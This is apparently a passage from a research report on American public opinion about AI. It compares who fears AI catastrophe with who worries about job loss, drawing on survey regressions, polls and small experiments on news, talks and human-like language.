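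For example, the coefficient linking trust in AI technologies to support for bans was −0.40 without perceived risk and −0.16 with it. It shrank because people who trusted AI saw less risk, and people who saw less risk were less likely to support bans. The change equals the link between trust and perceived risk, multiplied by the coefficient for perceived risk (0.61). The link between trust and perceived risk is therefore

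(−0.40 − (−0.16)) / 0.61 = −0.39.

These coefficients are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers are spread. A person who trusted AI one standard deviation more than an otherwise similar person typically perceived 0.39 standard deviations less risk, or about 0.6 points less on the seven-point scale. The regression for slowing AI down gives the same result. The table shows this calculation for the other predictors, averaged across the two regressions, whose results differ by less than 0.02.

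| Predictor | Link with perceived risk, other predictors held constant |
|---|---|
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.39 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.21 |
| Trust in governments | 0.02 |
| Exposure to AI and to stories about it | 0.12 |
| Older age | −0.12 |
| More conservative politics | 0.08 |
| Higher income | 0.04 |
| More education | 0.00 |
| Being a woman | 0.00 |

Links weaker than about 0.06 could easily be due to chance. In 2023, trust in AI was the strongest predictor of perceived risk, followed by trust in AI companies, while income and education barely predicted it.

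Among people with the same levels of trust in AI companies and in AI, those who trusted governments more did not see less risk. Trust in governments on its own had a correlation of −0.31 with perceived risk, but people who trusted governments usually trusted AI companies too (a correlation of 0.68).

The figure for companies is probably too high. One of the three questions about them was whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions. Anyone who fears loss of control would answer no, so that question partly measures the fear it is supposed to predict. The questions about trust in AI technologies avoid this problem because they cover chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI. Even so, a regression can't show whether distrust causes fear or results from it.

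The survey is also a limited test of economic position, because the regressions included income and education but not occupation, unemployment or savings.

Data from May 2024 show a similar pattern for general concern about AI. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked 1,330 American adults how concerned they were about eight possible outcomes, including a threat to their job, faked election photos and robots becoming conscious. With other characteristics held constant, people with the most trust in science were about one point less concerned on the seven-point scale than people with the least. Education had no clear link with concern. People with higher incomes were slightly more concerned, the opposite of what one would expect if financial hardship caused the concern.

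An analyst shouldn't treat that scale as a measure of catastrophe fear, because it averages the job question with the others and none of the eight outcomes is extinction.

### Why widespread distrust does not identify the fearful

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. These may be mostly the same people, but the totals are also consistent with a much smaller overlap.

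| Possible relationship | Concerned among the distrustful (74% of adults) | Concerned among everyone else (26%) |
|---|---|---|
| Distrustful people are less afraid | 64% | 100% |
| Trust and fear are unrelated | 73% | 73% |
| Distrustful people are more afraid | 99% | 0% |

Every row produces the published totals. The AIMS results suggest that distrustful people are more afraid, but we can't measure the difference unless Quinnipiac publishes the level of concern separately for people who trust the leaders and people who don't.

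In Anthropic's survey, many people distrusted AI companies without fearing a rogue AI. Only 15% of respondents said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and 27% were worried about AI going rogue. So at least 58% neither expressed trust in the companies nor worried about a rogue AI. Many of them may distrust large institutions in general, since trust in the federal government was only slightly higher, at 20%. Others may have been thinking of privacy or jobs.

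### News, fiction and direct argument

Surveys often combine very different kinds of media exposure. The AIMS exposure score averages how often people interact with AI and how often they read or watch material about it. The second question covers movies, comics, news, product descriptions and journal papers (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026, *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*), so someone who watches robot movies every day gets the same score on it as someone who reads technical papers every day.

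People with more of this exposure saw slightly less risk (a simple correlation of −0.11), but they saw slightly more when researchers held trust and other characteristics constant (a link of 0.12). The direction changed because people with more exposure also trusted AI more, and people who trusted AI more tended to see less risk.

Neither number shows whether exposure makes people afraid, because exposure may itself change how much people trust AI.

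Science fiction seems to influence fear of AI less than its reputation suggests. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) used the same 2023 survey and found that people who thought reality matches science fiction perceived slightly more risk from AI. But that belief was more strongly linked to trusting AI and feeling positive about it. Science fiction fans also tended to trust AI more. Movies may shape how people picture killer robots without much affecting who is afraid.

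The best evidence on news comes from the Zurich experiments, in which headlines about existential risk slightly raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. Participants saw randomly assigned headlines, so the experiments don't show whether people who follow the news closely are more afraid than people who ignore it.

Direct argument may have a larger effect. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He gave a 13-minute talk, had a longer conversation with a host who raised counterarguments, and then took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares answers from 89 of the roughly 180 attendees before and after the event. They were asked how likely AI would be to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies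 went largely unimpeded, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their minds most. Attendees' estimates before the event were not significantly related to how much they had already heard, so different starting estimates don't explain why newcomers changed more. This also counts against the idea that people become steadily more afraid as they hear more of the arguments, at least among people who choose to attend such a talk.

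The event had no control group, so the study can't separate the effect of the arguments from other causes. For example, some people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even though the survey was anonymous. Soares also co-wrote the study. A better test would also survey a second audience before and after a lecture on something else.

The audience also differed from the public. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a national poll in July 2023.

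### An experiment on human-like descriptions

Some critics blame fear of AI on language that makes it sound human. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they gave 718 American participants seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest movies. Half the versions used human-like language, and the others had the same content without it. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think," while its counterpart referred to the mechanisms behind the models.

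Before and after reading, participants answered questions about whether humans could lose control of AI and whether AI would replace human workers. The experiment is one of the few to cover both subjects with the same people. Human-like language made little or no difference to their answers on either subject. For loss of control, the result was clearer for recommendation systems than for language models, where the evidence was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues note that such language could have an effect if repeated over years, which a single session can't test.

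Another 97 people read three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms from AI. Afterward they viewed AI's impact on society less favorably and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control was inconclusive. But their answers about AI replacing workers were about seven times as likely if the articles had no effect as if they had one.

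This suggests that reading about catastrophe can make people see AI as more dangerous without changing what they expect it to do to jobs. But the questions about work measured job worry poorly, because they covered things like whether AI would equal human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years and whether people would prefer it. Someone could expect AI to match human doctors without fearing unemployment. Participants also saw different statements about losing control before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect.

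Hou and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, as the Zurich researchers did. When Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis gave the AIMS survey to both a Prolific sample and a more representative one in late 2024, the Prolific users felt 0.3 points less threatened by AI on a seven-point scale. Differences in age, sex, income and politics didn't account for the gap. The random assignment still makes the comparison between the two kinds of language fair, but Americans who don't use Prolific might react differently.

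### Party, age, gender and religion

Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to fear extinction. In a survey that ended on March 1, 2026, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. This 9-point gap is somewhat larger than its margin of error of about ±7.5 points, but much smaller than the party gaps in the same survey on technology's effects on economic inequality (26 points) and the environment (36 points).

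The party difference is recent. In the 2023 AIMS data, conservatives perceived slightly more risk than liberals with similar levels of trust. YouGov found conservatives about as concerned as liberals about AI ending humanity that year, and Palm and colleagues found no party difference in general concern in May 2024. By September 2026, liberals were far more concerned than conservatives in YouGov's polling, so a profile based on 2023 data would miss this difference.

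A change of government may have contributed. In YouGov's March survey, when a Republican was president, 50% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats trusted the U.S. government to use technology responsibly. However, trust in governments was not independently associated with perceived risk in 2023, so this explanation needs testing with newer data.

Younger people perceived somewhat more risk in the AIMS survey, but only compared with older people who had similar trust and exposure. Palm and colleagues cite polling in which younger people were more likely to trust AI, and that trust could cancel out much of the difference between age groups as a whole. In the Seismic message test, messages about extinction did less badly among people aged 18 to 24, which is a hint that the young take extinction more seriously.

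The results on gender are similar. Women and men with equal trust in AI perceived equal risk. But when Bullock and colleagues added trust to their regression, the link between being a woman and wanting to slow AI down fell by half, which suggests that women trusted AI less. As a group, they may therefore have been somewhat more afraid. Palm and colleagues found higher general concern among women, by 0.27 points on the seven-point scale.

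Very religious people scored about half a point higher on that scale than people who weren't religious at all. It is less clear whether religion predicts fear of catastrophe. Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis list being religious among the most consistent predictors in their survey, along with age, gender, politics and exposure to stories about AI. To make the list, a characteristic had to predict at least five of eight attitudes. Only three of the eight were about risk or caution, so a characteristic could make the list without predicting fear. The other five included positive feelings toward AI and concern for its welfare.

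### People asked about both fears

The best way to compare the two profiles is to ask the same people about both fears. *Women Worry, Men Adopt* (2026) uses a survey of about 4,950 people covering AI risks that included job displacement, loss of human agency and terrorism. The paper reports how many people named each risk, what share of them were women and what share used AI frequently. These figures let us calculate how common each concern was in each group.

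| Risk named | Women | Men | Frequent AI users | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job displacement | 39% | 36% | 30% | 39% |
| Loss of human agency | 28% | 29% | 21% | 29% |
| Terrorism | 21% | 18% | 17% | 20% |

Frequent AI users were nine points less likely than other people to name job displacement and eight points less likely to name loss of human agency. Both gaps are well beyond chance. Because frequent users were less likely to name either concern, AI use doesn't distinguish people worried about jobs from people worried about human agency.

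Anthropic's much larger survey found a similar pattern. People who used AI daily at work and at home worried less about every harm on its list. They also trusted every institution more, including AI companies, so trust could explain part of the link between using AI and worrying less about it.

Age could explain some of it too. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt*, 30% of people aged 25 to 34 were frequent users, compared with under 3% of those 65 and over. If older people worry more about AI, frequent users would be less worried on average even if using AI had no effect on worry.

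The two concerns may differ slightly by gender. Women were three percentage points more likely than men to name job displacement, just outside the margin of error of about ±2.7, but no more likely to name loss of human agency. Someone who dislikes algorithms making decisions for people could name loss of agency without expecting machines to escape human control, so that concern isn't quite fear of catastrophe.

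*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, 2024) found that half of 326 students were concerned that AI would hurt their job prospects, and 40% thought extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. The 40% figure is 30 points below the national figure for voters a year earlier. Almost 90% of the students used generative AI, so the lower figure fits the pattern of users being less afraid. But Harvard students differ from voters in many other ways, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2024. The survey's two questions are also hard to compare, because one was about the students' own careers and the other was about policy.

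### The two profiles side by side

The table combines these findings with the earlier ones on job worry. Most rows compare different surveys, so the table shows where the profiles seem to differ rather than by how much.

| Predictor | Job worry | Catastrophe fear |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Higher where AI can do more of the work | Hardly tested |
| Income | Stronger worry in poorer households | Little or no link |
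| Education | Graduates more pessimistic about the country's jobs, but results on own jobs conflict | No link in 2023 |
| Age | Results conflict on the country's jobs; workers under 30 less worried about their own than those aged 30 to 49 | Slightly higher among the young, at equal trust |
| Gender | Women more worried in some surveys | No clear difference |
| Party | Democrats more pessimistic about the country's jobs | Democrats more worried by 2026, but not in 2023 |
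| Frequent AI use | Less worry about job loss as a harm of AI, but more about one's own job | Less worry |
| Trust in AI and AI companies | Hardly tested | Less fear among the trusting |
| Media exposure | Hardly tested | Alarming talks and headlines may raise it; effect of everyday habits unclear |

The clearest difference is economic. A person's work and income help predict worry about job loss, especially the loss of their own job, but income had almost no link with perceived risk from AI. Occupation also seems to make little difference to fear of catastrophe, though the evidence is limited. In YouGov's March survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned about a technology ending the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans.

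Party and frequent AI use are both related to both fears, at least to some extent. Democrats worry more about the country's jobs and, by 2026, about extinction. Frequent users worry less about AI's harms in general but think their own jobs are more at risk.

Researchers have mostly tested trust against measures of general risk, so it's too early to say that it predicts only fear of catastrophe. It could predict worry about job loss just as well. In Latin America, people who trusted institutions and were optimistic about the economy worried only slightly less about robots taking their jobs, but trust in institutions isn't the same as trust in AI.

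Researchers who compare who fears job loss with who fears catastrophe often mistakenly conclude that a characteristic matters more for one fear because it significantly predicts that fear but not the other. Suppose women rate their worry about jobs 0.30 points higher than men do, and their fear of catastrophe 0.20 points higher, each with a margin of error of ±0.25. Only the gap for jobs is statistically significant, but the two gaps differ by just 0.10 points, which could easily be chance.

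A sounder method is to subtract each person's catastrophe rating from their job-loss rating and use the difference as the outcome in a single regression. A characteristic that raises both ratings equally won't predict the difference, so any characteristic that does predict it matters more for one fear than for the other. The two questions need the same rating scale and similar wording.

Anthropic could do most of this with its existing survey, which recorded people's education, party, AI use and trust in AI companies, as well as their worries about job loss and catastrophe.
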